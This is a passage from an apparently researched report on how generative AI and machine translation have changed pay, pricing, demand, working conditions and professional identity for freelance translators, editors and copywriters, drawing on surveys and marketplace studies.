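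|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | €46.80 |
| 20% | 25% | €41.60 |
| 30% | 43% | €36.40 |
| 40% | 67% | €31.20 |
| 50% | 100% | €26.00 |

The translator's hourly pay stays the same when the discount equals the share of time saved. Working 30 percent faster saves 23 percent of the time, so any discount above 23 percent lowers it.

In the agency work logs from 2019 to 2021, post-editors completed 66 percent more words per hour. At that speed, with a 40 percent discount, the translator in the example would earn €39.84 an hour, almost exactly the old rate, and the agency and its client would keep the whole saving. The logs probably overstate that saving. Speeds also varied widely between languages. The same translator would earn about €55 an hour at the speeds recorded for English into French, but about €22 at those for English into Swedish, so a flat discount raises hourly pay for some post-editors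 and lowers it for others.

The 40 percent gap is between the average rates of different groups, 90 Belgians who gave a rate for translation and 40 who gave one for post-editing, so it does not show how much any one translator lost by switching. Post-editing rates ranged from €0.04 to €0.10, and at least one respondent's was no lower than the average translation rate.

A survey by the agency GTS Translation suggests smaller discounts. About half of the freelancers who answered offered no discount for post-editing, saying it can take as long as translating, and most of the others offered 10 to 30 percent off. But the agency asked what discounts translators offer, while Girletti and Lefer collected the rates translators actually charge. Freelancers who offer no discount may get no post-editing work.

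Agencies often make further deductions for sentences that resemble earlier translations. In Belgium, they did so in 81 percent of cases where they paid for post-editing by the word. Suppose 300 words of a 1,000-word job resemble old sentences and the agency pays half price for them. The fee falls from €60 to €51, or 5.1 cents a word, and the translator must now post-edit 784 words an hour to earn €40. The deduction is reasonable if those 300 words take half as long. But the post-editing rate already assumes that much of the text needs little work, so the agency may be deducting some of the same saving twice.

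### Should post-editors charge by the hour?

When Girletti and Lefer asked translators in Belgium and Switzerland which pricing method suits freelancers best for post-editing, 59 of 81 Belgians and 76 of 94 Swiss chose hourly rates. The usual reason was that an hourly rate accounts for the quality of the machine's draft. If the draft is bad, the client pays for the extra time instead of the translator losing money.

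Belgian agencies nevertheless paid by the word in 63 of the 79 cases that respondents described. Swiss freelancers who post-edited for direct clients charged by the hour in 44 of 62 cases, at an average of 94 Swiss francs. That was slightly more than the 90 francs they charged direct clients for revising human translations, so these clients did not treat post-editing as inferior work.

The difference probably has more to do with who the clients are than with national habits. Of the Swiss who offered post-editing, 60 percent did it for direct clients, compared with 16 percent of the Belgians, who mostly got it through agencies. A translator who deals directly with the client can explain why a bad draft takes longer to edit, while a freelancer working through an agency usually receives an offer with the price already set.

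An hourly rate can also be low. The seven Belgians who reported an hourly agency rate for post-editing received €33 on average. A translator paid €0.06 a word would earn the same by doing about 550 words an hour, and more by working faster. Gaële Gagné, a French translator and business consultant whom Girletti and Lefer cite, objects that hourly rates are hard to estimate in advance and penalise experienced people who work efficiently. She prefers a price for the whole project. This lets translators keep the benefit of working fast, but they again bear the risk of a bad draft unless they can see it before quoting.

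Sixty percent of the Swiss respondents were satisfied with their incomes, compared with 38 percent of the Belgians. This difference can't be credited to hourly pay, because the Swiss also had more direct clients and more experience, and charged far more for everything. In both countries, dissatisfied respondents complained mostly about low rates and seldom about the pricing method.

French translators have long been reluctant to post-edit. In a 2022 survey by their national association, summarised by Bowker and Rodrigues, 57 percent refused such work because they found it uninteresting or too badly paid. It made up about 20 percent of business for those who accepted it. In a French survey that Girletti and Lefer published in 2026, some translators remained fairly optimistic about their careers, but others still found post-editing less attractive than translation, especially when clients imposed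 it and paid less for it.

These complaints are hard to separate because jobs with an imposed machine draft usually also pay less. If translators refused post-editing even at the full translation rate, that would show that they object to the work itself. Few agencies have a reason to offer that rate, since they use machine drafts largely to cut costs.

### Control over the work

A translator can use a lot of technology and still feel in control of it. Jiménez-Crespo (2024), in *Exploring professional translators’ attitudes towards control and autonomy in the human-centred AI*, surveyed 50 full-time translators in the United States who answered by mid-June 2024. They reported high levels of control and autonomy over their tools, and said they were forced to use them to a moderate degree.

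These findings seem to conflict, but the written answers help to explain them. For several respondents, autonomy meant being free to turn down any job that required a tool they did not want. A freelancer with enough clients can do this even if half the agencies in the market insist on post-editing, but one who needs the next job to pay the rent can't afford to refuse, despite having the same right. Since Jiménez-Crespo recruited mostly through professional associations and only accepted full-time translators with more than two years' experience, the sample probably contains more of the first kind.

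The respondents expected to have less control in future, and they mostly blamed agencies, project managers, clients and technology companies rather than the software. Jiménez-Crespo connects this with other studies in which translators saw "digital Taylorism" as a greater threat than AI itself. The term describes managers using software to divide office work into small timed steps, as the American engineer Frederick Taylor did with factory work. Post-editors work in much this way when they receive isolated segments, some of them locked, with a deadline calculated from an expected number of words per hour.

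Jiménez-Crespo returned to the same survey in *Human-Centered AI and the Future of Translation Technologies* (2025). When the translators wrote about what autonomy would mean in a future with more AI, they most often mentioned control over the final text, followed by the ability to switch the tools on and off. A translator who chooses to use a model already has both. An agency could also offer them by unlocking every segment and letting the translator hide the machine's suggestions, but hiding them would be of little use if the agency still paid the post-editing rate.

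Translators in the British survey also reported a lack of control at work. Sakamoto and colleagues asked them to rate statements from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. Their ratings for control averaged 2.91, compared with 3.45 in an earlier survey of British university staff. The translators scored higher than the university staff on all five other aspects of working life compared, including stress and the balance between home and work. Freelancers may choose their hours but still have little influence over how an agency organises a job.

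People who did more post-editing scored lower on seven measures. The link was strongest for job fit, meaning how well the work uses a translator's skills and knowledge, followed by relations with agencies and clients, then control at work. It was weakest for perceived fairness of pay.

Pay may have come last, even though post-editing rates are so low, partly because dissatisfaction with pay was widespread among all the translators. Only just over a quarter felt fairly paid for their experience and about half did not, so many who did little or no post-editing were unhappy too. The order also suggests that a better rate would not solve everything, since someone who spent years learning to write well may find correcting a machine's punctuation dull however well it pays.

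Sakamoto and colleagues' data show that post-editing is associated with worse working lives for translators. They write that post-editing causes the harm, but the data don't establish this. Translators with more direct clients felt better paid and more in control, and were also less willing to take on post-editing. Much of the apparent harm could therefore come from depending on agencies, which means more post-editing and less bargaining power. A shortage of work could also explain the association, by making translators unhappy and more likely to accept whatever an agency offers.

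Dislike of technology is a less likely explanation. The people who did the most post-editing were more positive than others about translation technology and more convinced that MT was useful. Even so, the average score for enjoying post-editing was only 2.36. People with more than ten years' experience, who had started their careers before neural MT made post-editing common, were less willing to do it.

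According to ITI's *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026), translators who face unclear rates, have little control over how work is structured and take no part in decisions about projects report lower wellbeing and are more likely to consider leaving. Based on the survey, ITI advises agencies to publish clear rates and workflows and to involve translators in shaping them.

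The survey supports the advice about control quite well, since control at work was one of the three factors most closely tied to translators' intention to stay in the profession for five years. The evidence for clear rates is weaker, because Sakamoto and colleagues report no separate result for how clear rates were. A clear rate can still be a bad one, but it lets a translator do the calculation above before accepting a job. That calculation is much more reliable if the agency also shows a page of the draft. If the page suggests a speed of 450 words an hour instead of 700, the translator can ask for more money or refuse the job.

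### The companies' side

Agencies are under pressure from their clients, who know that a machine can translate for almost nothing. In the 2025 European Language Industry Survey, which Girletti and Lefer summarise, more than half of the translation projects at language service companies involved machine translation. Half of the companies said AI was directly hurting their business, because clients outsourced less or pushed down the price of post-editing.

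An agency can cut a translator's pay by about half without earning more itself. In an invented example, a client pays the agency €0.16 a word, of which €0.10 goes to the translator and €0.06 covers sales, project management, checking and profit. The client then demands post-editing at €0.10. The agency pays the translator €0.06 and keeps €0.04, which also has to cover the MT system. The translator's rate has fallen by 40 percent and the agency's share by a third. If another client agrees to pay €0.14 and the translator still gets €0.06, the agency keeps €0.08, more than before. Both cases fit the Belgian rates. Translators rarely see what the client pays, so they can't tell which case they are in.

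Companies also have reasons to prefer paying by the word. In a 2024 study that Girletti and Lefer cite, Sakamoto and Bawa Mason discussed pricing with representatives of eight British language service companies. The representatives considered hourly rates among the least useful methods, along with rates based on edit distance, which measures how much of the draft the translator changes. They also recognised that word rates can be bad for freelancers.

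Word rates probably appeal because everyone knows the price before the job starts. With an hourly rate, the agency has to promise its client a fixed sum without knowing how long the translator will take. Payment by edit distance gives translators almost nothing for checking a correct sentence against the original, although this is the check that finds a missing "not", and it rewards them for changing things that were fine. The number of edits is also a poor guide to how long a text takes to correct, as the timing studies found.

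The British Association of Translation Companies (ATC, 2026) interviewed agencies with a dozen to several hundred employees for its industry report on the first quarter of 2026. Nearly all of them used AI, but how and how much varied widely. Freelancers who refuse to work with AI may therefore lose access to many agencies, though they may be able to escape bad terms by moving to another agency. ATC divides the agencies into "Innovators" and "Followers", with a possible third group of "Power Users", but these categories describe how companies adopt AI and don't show whether Innovators treat translators better or worse.

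Jimenez-Andres and Ibrahim (2025), in *Human-centered AI*, analysed 45 blog and social media posts about generative AI and other new tools, along with the comments below them. Companies tended to write about efficiency, handling more text and staying competitive, while freelancers wrote about quality, insecure work, falling standards and the loss of control. The contrast is real but may be a little smaller than these posts suggest, because an agency's blog is partly advertising to clients and satisfied freelancers have less reason to post.

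### Repairing AI text

Editors and copywriters face a similar arrangement when a client generates a text with a chatbot and hires them to make it publishable. There is usually no agency or standard discount. The client describes the job as a quick edit and offers a correspondingly low fee.

Suppose a copywriter used to charge $150 for a 1,000-word article that took four hours, or $37.50 an hour. A client now sends an article written by ChatGPT and offers $40 to "humanise" it, expecting an hour's work. The copywriter finds two statistics without a source and a customer story that nobody at the company recognises. Finding replacements and rewriting the paragraphs around them takes three hours, so the job pays about $13 an hour. The $40 might have been fair if the client had given the model accurate facts and a clear brief.

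Repairing a chatbot's article can be harder than post-editing a translation because there is no original to check a doubtful sentence against. An editor who can't understand a sentence would normally ask the author what it means. But if the author is a client who pasted in a prompt and skimmed the result, the client may not know either. The editor then has to decide what the text should say, which is a writer's work, for an editor's fee or less.

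Demand for this kind of repair seems to be growing. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) cites a Guardian report that job listings for cleaning up AI output had risen 87 percent. Freelancers complained that clients offered too little for the work.

The 87 percent rise does not show how much of this work there is, since it could mean going from 100 listings to 187. Cleanup can mean repairing pictures or code as well as text, so the share of listings that would suit an editor or copywriter could be well under half. Several listings may come from one client, and some get no takers at the price offered. Clients may also now use terms such as "AI cleanup" for jobs they would once have listed as editing, which would raise the count without creating any new work.

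The complaints about pay are believable but come from few people. Freelance Informer's *AI F\*ups* reports that freelancers who fix AI output earn a fraction of what they used to, and that some take the work out of financial desperation. Its account comes from Al-Sibai's *Desperate Companies Now Hiring Humans to Fix What AI Botched*, which draws on NBC News interviews, including one with an illustrator who repairs AI-made logos. All three reports rely on largely the same interviews and are only partly about writing.

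Girletti and Lefer compared what translators charge for correcting machine output with what they charge for ordinary translation, but nobody seems to have asked editors and copywriters how their charges for correcting AI text compare with those for ordinary work of the same length. The 35 percent of commercial writers who told ProCopywriters that they were obliged to use AI do not fill this gap, because they include people whose employers provide a chatbot as well as those who receive finished drafts. Until someone collects the rates, editors are probably safest reading the text before naming a price, and quoting for rewriting when it needs rewriting.

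## Have demand and income fallen?

Many freelance writers and translators say AI has reduced their work and income. Studies of online freelance marketplaces suggest that ChatGPT caused some of the fall in demand in its first year, especially for short writing and translation jobs. The evidence is weaker for people with steady clients or salaries, and most of the data that can separate AI from other causes end in 2023.

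### What writers report

In the Gotham survey of August and September 2025, Bernoff asked 806 writing professionals how AI had changed their income and the demand for their work. All of them freelanced or worked in agencies of ten people or fewer. Forty-five percent reported lower demand and 40 percent reported lower income, while about half saw no change in either.

| AI use | Demand fell | Demand rose | Income fell | Income rose |
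|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 35% | 21% | 31% | 25% |
| Basic | 42% | 7% | 36% | 8% |
| Dabblers | 48% | 3% | 42% | 6% |
| Non-users | 47% | 2% | 44% | 1% |
| All | 45% | 6% | 40% | 7% |

Advanced users were far more likely than other respondents to report growth, but even among them, more had lost work than gained it. The table doesn't show that a non-user could win back clients by using AI more, because cause and effect may run either way, as with the income gap between these groups.

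These answers depend on what the writers believe about their clients. When a client stops sending work, a copywriter rarely learns whether the reason was ChatGPT, a cheaper writer or a smaller budget, so some will wrongly blame AI and others will have lost work to it without knowing. The answers also don't measure the size of the loss, since a writer who lost one small job counts the same as one who lost half a year's income.

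Salaried writers reported fewer losses. Among those in companies and larger agencies, 10 percent said their organisation had laid off writers because it expected the remaining staff to be more productive with AI. Another 17 percent didn't know. The comparison with freelancers slightly understates losses among salaried writers, because a writer who lost a staff job and went freelance would be counted as a freelancer.

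Bernoff also found that 43 percent of the writing professionals personally knew another who had lost a job to AI. This sounds like a huge loss, but a small one could produce it. Suppose 1 percent of writers have lost their jobs to AI and each respondent knows 50 writers. The chance of knowing at least one of the unlucky ones is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent

Several respondents may also have been thinking of the same person.

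### What translators report

In a Society of Authors survey in January 2024, just over a year after ChatGPT's launch, more than a third of translators said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced their income. Some had presumably kept their clients but accepted lower fees, since more people reported lower income than lost work. The respondents were volunteers from a British authors' union, many of them literary translators, and their answers are nearly three years old.

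ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) is part of an annual series that covers the trade more broadly. Its 1,322 participants included 654 independent professionals and 179 language service companies. They reported whether their turnover had risen or fallen in 2024, and the researchers converted the answers into a score between −2 (everyone reports a strong decrease) and +2 (everyone reports a strong increase). Independent professionals scored −0.31 and companies −0.40.

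A group would score −0.31 if 41 percent reported an ordinary decrease, 10 percent an ordinary increase and the rest no change, however large or small those changes were. The score therefore does not mean that freelancers' turnover fell by 31 percent.

The companies also gave the size of the change. Half had lost turnover, by 19 percent on average, and 18 percent had gained, by 16 percent on average. If turnover at the others stayed the same, the average change was

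(0.50 × −19%) + (0.18 × 16%) ≈ −7%

This figure gives a two-person agency the same weight as one with 200 employees, so it doesn't measure the whole market. Most participating companies were small, and every size group below €10 million in revenue reported a fall.

Companies and freelancers had both been too optimistic about 2024. In the previous year's survey, the share expecting growth that year exceeded the share expecting a decline by 31 percentage points among companies and 12 among freelancers. For 2025, the share expecting growth was only 2 points higher than the share expecting a decline among freelancers, and 2 points lower among companies. ELIS Research warns that the answers partly reflect the general mood in the market, so the reported turnover deserves more weight than the forecasts.

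Prices began falling in 2023 and fell more visibly in 2024. Freelancers expected a further drop in 2025, while companies expected their prices and the rates they pay to stay fairly stable. ELIS Research suggests that freelancers may have been thinking of large agencies, which bargain harder and seldom answer the survey.

The companies' gross margin on translation stayed at 38 percent. This is the share of the client's price left after direct costs such as freelancers' fees. At that margin, an agency that charges €0.16 a word has about €0.10 for direct costs. If competition pushes its price down to €0.13 and the margin stays the same, it has about €0.08. A stable margin in a falling market suggests that agencies passed much of the price cut on to their suppliers, although some may have saved money by using more machine translation.

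A freelancer's income can fall faster than the amount of work. Suppose a translator used to translate 400,000 words a year at €0.10, for €40,000. The next year there are 10 percent fewer words, and a fifth of them arrive as post-editing at €0.06:

(288,000 × €0.10) + (72,000 × €0.06) = €33,120

The translator now handles 10 percent fewer words and earns 17 percent less. If the machine drafts are good, some of the lost income reflects shorter hours.

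Other results are less negative. According to ELIS Research, the share of freelancers earning enough from their work had declined only marginally, even though their confidence in freelancing had dropped sharply. In Belgium, 114 members of CBTI, the national association of translators and interpreters, answered a survey about AI shortly before summer 2025. Turnover in 2024 was stable for 31.6 percent of them, up for slightly fewer and down for slightly more.

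The Belgian result is partly reassuring, since freelancers' turnover goes up and down in any year, and in a steeply declining market many more of them would see it fall than rise. But the association's members include interpreters, whose spoken work is harder to automate, and a stable turnover is worth less after a year of inflation.

The 2026 edition of the European survey does not seem to show a recovery. Bowker and Rodrigues list it among the European surveys in which translators reported less work. Aboelezz and colleagues quote its description of a transition as "uneven and progressing at different speeds across the market". Neither source gives the new scores for turnover or prices, so neither shows whether the decline has slowed since 2024.

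Bowker and Rodrigues found that lost work was also common among the 307 Quebec translators who answered their question about it in late 2025, though some weren't sure whether they had lost any. The survey counted machine translation as AI, so a translator who lost a client to DeepL in 2019 could correctly answer yes.

### How researchers estimate AI's effect

Economists try to isolate ChatGPT's effect using a method called difference-in-differences, which compares work ChatGPT could do with work it couldn't, before and after its launch. In an invented example, a freelance website has 100 job posts a week for writers and 100 for video editors before the launch.

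| Job posts a week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (exposed to ChatGPT) | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Video editing (not exposed) | 100 | 90 | −10 |

The video editors' posts fell by 10 for reasons that had nothing to do with ChatGPT, perhaps because clients were short of money. The method assumes that writing posts would have fallen by 10 as well, so it attributes only the remaining 20 to ChatGPT:

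(70 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −20

Without ChatGPT, the website would have had 90 posts for writers, so the 70 that remain are about 22 percent below the expected level.

The estimate is reliable only if the two kinds of work would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. Researchers can check whether they did so before the launch, but not whether they would have continued to. If companies cut their marketing budgets in the same months, writers would lose more posts than video editors even without ChatGPT, and the estimate would be too high.

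ChatGPT can also affect the comparison group. If clients use the money they save on writing to buy five extra video jobs, the video posts fall only to 95 and the estimated effect grows to 25. If ChatGPT also reduces demand for video editors because it can write their scripts, the estimate will be too small.

### Jobs and earnings on freelance marketplaces

Hui, Reshef and Zhou used this method in a 2024 study of Upwork, a large marketplace for freelancers. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, freelancers who offered services it could perform, such as copyediting and proofreading, took on 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less than they otherwise would have. That works out to about 3 percent less per job.

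Freelancers with excellent records were no safer than others, and Hui, Reshef and Zhou found some signs that the best were affected more. This fits Noy and Zhang's experiment, in which ChatGPT helped weak writers catch up with strong ones. A client who can get acceptable text from a cheaper writer who uses a chatbot has less reason to pay for the best writers.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found a much larger effect when they counted job posts. They analysed about 1.4 million posts on a global freelance platform between July 2021 and July 2023, and compared jobs that ChatGPT could easily do with jobs that needed more manual work, such as video and audio editing. Within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, posts for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21 percent relative to posts for the more manual jobs. Posts for writing jobs alone fell by about 30 percent.

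Effects of 2 percent and 30 percent can both be right because they measure different things. Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed freelancers who were already on the site, many of whom had regular clients. Job posts come mostly from clients looking for someone new, and are easy to abandon. A shop owner who tries ChatGPT before posting a $40 job may never return to the site, but a company that has worked with the same editor for three years is less likely to switch within eight months. Many marketplace posts also never lead to a contract, so not every lost post would have become a job.

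The writing and coding jobs that remained on the platform were more complex and paid better, according to Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, but freelancers faced more competition for them. Higher average pay can be misleading, because the average rises when low-paid jobs disappear. Suppose clients post five jobs at $40 and one at $400, an average of $100. If three of the $40 jobs disappear, the average rises to $160, even though total spending falls from $600 to $480 and the remaining jobs pay the same as before.

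In their 2025 "winners and losers" study, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues sorted more than 3 million job posts into 116 groups of skills, separating translation from other work. They then judged whether ChatGPT could replace each skill group, complement it or do neither. Demand for replaceable skills, including writing and translation, fell 20 to 50 percent below the level the researchers would have expected without ChatGPT. Jobs lasting one to three weeks declined the most. Demand for machine learning programmers rose 24 percent over the same period, so clients had not simply stopped hiring freelancers.

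Together, the three studies are strong evidence that ChatGPT reduced demand for writing on these marketplaces soon after it appeared. When it arrived, posts for writers fell much further than posts for other freelancers, which a general economic slowdown would not easily explain.

But the marketplaces handle only part of the work in these trades. Publishers, translation agencies and law firms mostly use freelancers they already know. Clients who post short jobs for strangers to bid on probably care more about price and can more easily make do with a chatbot, so the fall was likely smaller outside the marketplaces at first.

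None of the studies shows what happened after the models improved. The effect could be larger now, because today's models can do jobs that clients in 2023 still had to give to people. But the clients who were easiest to lose may have left in the first year. Many freelancers reported reduced demand in 2025, which suggests that the effect did not go away, though it doesn't show whether the effect grew.

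### Employment, and who now gets the task

In a 2025 paper, Frey and Llanos-Paredes studied an earlier technology, Google Translate, by comparing local labour markets across the United States where people took it up at different rates between 2010 and 2023. For each percentage point of growth in machine translation use, translators' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points less. For example, if translators' jobs in a city would have grown by 5 percent, they grew by 4.3 percent instead.

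The two economists estimate that the country would have added about 28,000 more translator jobs over the whole period without machine translation. The number of translators could still have grown, but more slowly than it otherwise would have. The estimate may be too high if the places that adopted Google Translate quickly differed in other ways that affected translators.

Canada's federal Translation Bureau, the country's major employer of translators, plans to cut its workforce by 25 percent by 2030, according to a CBC News report that Bowker and Rodrigues cite. This is about 5 percent of the original staff a year. If careers last 30 years, roughly 3 percent of staff retire every year anyway, so the bureau could make much of the cut by not replacing them. Newcomers would then bear most of the loss. The plan is only weak evidence of what AI can do, because a government may cut staff to save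 money before it knows whether the tools can take over the work.

Private employers have cut staff too. In the 2025 European survey, 39 percent of language service companies had fewer staff than the year before and 11 percent had more. Among the translation departments of companies and public bodies, 32 percent had fewer and 10 percent had more. Freelancers may still be more exposed than employees. Bowker and Rodrigues point out that a company with its own translators can cut outside work first and may move employees into new roles, such as managing data.

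People who used to delegate work know better than freelancers who or what does it now. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed American adults in July 2026 about ten common work tasks. Twenty percent said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to pass to a coworker or contractor. The most common were analysing data (7.1 percent of respondents), reading work documents (5.7 percent) and maintaining records (5.3 percent).

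The sample is much better than those of the writers' and translators' surveys, because the polling company Ipsos recruits its panel from randomly selected addresses instead of relying on volunteers. But the survey covers American workers in general. It doesn't show how many of the lost tasks would have gone to a copywriter or an editor, and a colleague who loses one task may still have plenty of others.

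Epoch AI also found that workers used 66 percent of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. If a manager writes a newsletter with AI and barely edits it, the company may not need a copywriter or an editor. That lost work would not appear in a survey of copywriters if the manager had never hired one.

### Rival explanations

Machine translation (MT) is the strongest alternative to generative AI as an explanation for translators' losses. Frey and Llanos-Paredes found that MT was already replacing some of translators' work before ChatGPT, and participants in the 2025 European survey blamed both AI and dedicated MT systems. Much of what translators attribute to AI could therefore be due to dedicated systems such as DeepL. MT is a weaker explanation for copywriters' and editors' losses, because they had never competed with it, and it can't easily account for a sudden drop in writing jobs in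 early 2023.

Clients' budgets also affect demand, and translation departments in the same survey reported that theirs were falling, with a score of −0.24. But AI may itself be the reason for a budget cut, if a finance director expects it to make translation cheaper. Translators can then lose work because of expectations about AI, before anyone has tested the tools or used them to translate.

When asked why activity had declined, 77 percent of agencies chose structural changes in the industry, mainly the rapid spread of language technology and the way clients now buy translations. Another 14 percent expected business to return to normal, and 9 percent chose external factors such as the economy or geopolitics. These are opinions, and a bad year and widespread discussion of language technology may have influenced them.

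The differences between countries suggest that technology was not the only cause:

| Country | Companies that took part | Turnover score for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 10 | −0.80 |
| France | 24 | −0.65 |
| Italy | 23 | −0.39 |
| United Kingdom | 13 | −0.38 |
| Spain | 16 | −0.06 |

Turnover barely fell in Spain but fell at many agencies in France, even though agencies in all five countries had access to much the same models. Differences in local economies, clients and languages could explain the gap. It could also be due to chance, since the data cover only ten companies in Belgium and 16 in Spain.

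More competition can lower a translator's income even if total demand stays the same. Freelancers in the European survey said competition had increased in 2024 and expected it to increase further, although they also expected the number of providers to fall slightly. The most likely reason is that nearly as many people were competing for less work. Staff who lose their jobs may add to the competition by becoming freelancers, and AI may help inexperienced people enter the market. Just over half of the writing professionals in the Gotham survey were very or extremely concerned that inexperienced writers with AI were replacing experienced ones, though their concern doesn't prove it was happening.

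There is good evidence that AI caused at least some of the early losses for writers on freelance marketplaces. For translators, it is difficult to separate the effects of generative AI from those of machine translation and of clients' expectations of both. The effects on editors are the hardest to judge, because the marketplace studies usually count them with writers and the Gotham survey gives no separate figures for editors' income or the demand for their work.

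### Where work is growing

Some kinds of language work are growing. According to Bowker and Rodrigues, the 2026 European survey reported more business in entertainment, arts and culture. The 2025 edition cited outside research suggesting that companies in interpreting and audiovisual work were thriving. Audiovisual translators may have to fit a joke into a two-line subtitle or match an actor's lips, which requires more decisions than translating a washing machine manual.

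Translators who are losing general work are often advised to specialise, but the European figures from 2025 show that fewer freelancers and companies than in the previous year did more than half of their work for a single sector. Some specialists may have had to take jobs outside their field because their usual clients sent less work. New specialists would also be slow to appear in the data, since it takes years to learn enough law or medicine to be useful.

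Aboelezz and colleagues list growing roles for linguists beyond translation, including cultural advice, terminology, managing the risks of AI-generated text, and localisation. The list came from a strategy day at the Chartered Institute of Linguists in January 2026 and gives no job numbers or pay rates. It also includes general writing, editing and content creation, where Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found the steepest fall in job posts. Translators who move into copywriting may find new clients, but they will be competing with copywriters who have lost work.

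Large language companies seem to be doing better than small ones. According to LocReport's *The 2026 Slator Index* (2026), growth among the companies in Slator's index was concentrated in a few major players and in products that are built into clients' systems and charge by use. Smaller firms may find it harder to compete unless they find a niche or innovate quickly. A large company can earn more by selling automatic translation while buying less from freelancers, so its growth is weak evidence of how translators' incomes have changed.

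Public institutions still need some translators. In October 2026 the EU hoped to recruit new English translators from Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *The focus is finding people from Ireland* (2026). This will be difficult because Ireland has the lowest proportion of secondary school students who study two or more foreign languages, and Brexit has reduced the number of native English speakers with EU citizenship. The EU may therefore lack suitable candidates even if it needs fewer translators than it once did.

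## How do they now see their own value and future?

In interviews, most translators say generative AI has hardly changed their sense of who they are at work. But about three in ten Quebec translators surveyed in late 2025 were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI, and a quarter of the writing professionals in the Gotham survey had considered giving up their careers. Many translators still find the work fulfilling, though few would recommend it to a newcomer.

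### How translators describe themselves

Professional identity is a person's sense of who they are at work. In studies of translators, it depends on the tasks they do, the skill those tasks show and whether other people recognise that skill. A translator can lose one of these and keep the others. Someone who moves from writing translations to correcting them does different work but may keep a client's respect. A game translator interviewed by Mao and Zheng still did creative work but lost recognition for it because others credited it to AI.

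Of the 41 translators interviewed in spring 2025, 26 (63.4 percent) reported little disruption to their identity. Many had post-edited machine translation before, or used AI only for tasks they considered low-stakes. Ten (24.3 percent) felt that their identity had eroded, because the model's fluent text made their own skill seem less needed and gave them less to be proud of. This group ranged from newcomers to people with more than 20 years' experience. The other five (12.2 percent) had redefined their role, and thought that using AI well was now central to being a professional. One of them, who worked for a company, had come to think translation was most valuable when combined with another field, and was becoming a linguist who specialises in finance.

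The interviewees also summed up their role before and after they began using AI:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| "Moving forward with heavy stones" | "Flying with wings" |
| "Negotiators" | "Project managers", with AI as team members |
| "Frontline workers" | "Supervisors" |
| "Decoders" | "Word babysitters" |
| "Main producers" | "MT deliverymen" |

About half of the 41 people described their role in a new way. Only 15 reported an eroded or redefined identity, so at least six must have changed their description while reporting little disruption. Someone who goes from frontline worker to supervisor, for example, may feel promoted. Most of the new descriptions were positive, but newcomers more often chose bleak ones such as "brick carriers".

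The interviews probably make translators look more secure than they are. Most interviewees used AI often, and people who had already left translation because of it were unlikely to take part. Even with a random sample of 41, the true share of translators who would report little disruption could be from about 49 to 78 percent.

Recognition from others had also held up for most of them. Sixty-one percent said their clients' or employers' expectations were stable, and some academic clients had come to value linguists more because linguists could correct AI's errors. But a large internet company had closed its translation department, and a state-owned enterprise had given its translators secretarial work.

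### Does relying on AI make translators less satisfied?

In Mao and Zheng's questionnaire, 268 translators who used generative AI also rated statements about whether AI undermined their job satisfaction, reduced the use of their skills or made clients respect them less. The researchers then built a statistical model of three outcomes: job dissatisfaction, lack of recognition and loss of status. The model linked these to how the translators used AI, whether they saw it as an assistant, a collaborator or a mentor, and how they rated their own ability to use it critically, efficiently and ethically (their "AI literacy").

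Translators who used AI for complex tasks, such as creative translation, tended to think it contributed more value and therefore to see it as a collaborator. Those who saw it this way were less satisfied with their jobs. People with higher AI literacy reported less dissatisfaction and less loss of status. Mao and Zheng conclude that the findings confirm that relying on AI too much is harmful.

The model is too weak to confirm that. It explains only 8.5 percent of the differences between translators in dissatisfaction, 4.1 percent in recognition and 1.6 percent in status, so nearly everything that makes some more discontented than others comes from factors it leaves out. Even one of the clearer links, between AI literacy and satisfaction, is modest. If we ranked 100 translators from least to most dissatisfied, someone with average AI literacy would be about 50th, and someone who rates their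 literacy higher than 84 percent of colleagues rate theirs would be about 42nd.

Mao and Zheng also used a looser threshold than usual. They counted a link as significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 10 percent of the time, while researchers usually require less than 5 percent. If they tested 20 links that did not exist, they would on average wrongly find two of them instead of one. The main links with literacy met the stricter threshold, but the link between seeing AI as a collaborator and being dissatisfied met only the looser one.

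The model leaves out the 84 respondents who did not use generative AI, some of whom may have refused it because it threatened their idea of what a translator is. It also cannot show cause, because everyone answered only once. Dissatisfaction may lead to reliance on AI, since a translator who has stopped enjoying the job may hand over more of the hard parts. The result for literacy has a similar problem, because people who like AI probably rate themselves as good at using it and also report less harm from it. A training course therefore might not make a discontented translator any happier.

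The figure for status may be very low because clients who believe that machines can translate will think less of translators whether or not they use AI. Mao and Zheng's interviews also suggest that status depends more on clients' attitudes and the profession's long-standing low profile than on translators' habits.

Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) found the opposite link in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*. In their survey of 403 American writing professionals, those who saw AI more as a collaborator were more satisfied with their jobs and felt more productive.

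"Collaborator" means different things in the two studies. In Mao and Zheng's questionnaire, the main alternative was "assistant", so translators who chose "collaborator" were giving AI a higher rank. Varanasi and colleagues asked writers to rate statements such as one saying that they must collaborate with AI to get good results, and a writer who disagrees may have no use for AI at all. The translators also judged whether AI had harmed their satisfaction, while the writers judged whether they liked their work. The link in the American study is also small, since seeing AI as a collaborator, rivalry, age, sex and education together explain 4.6 percent of the differences in satisfaction.

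### Fulfilling work that few would recommend

In *Love's labour's found?*, Penet, Walker and Lambert (2026) follow the economist David Spencer in defining meaningful work as work that meets people's needs for freedom and creativity and lets them develop their potential. They surveyed members of two British professional bodies in October 2023 and analysed the answers of 216 freelance translators living in the UK. Of these, 69.3 percent found their work very or somewhat fulfilling.

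Freedom seems to matter most to these translators. They ranked control over their own schedule first among ten professional priorities, and about three-quarters of their comments about working hours were positive. They also valued variety and creativity. One translator interviewed by Chechelnitsky and colleagues said, "you're translating feelings, not just words". Another had to work out how to describe a Hot Pocket, an American microwave snack, to Chinese readers. The right description depends on what those readers already know, so it can't be found in a dictionary.

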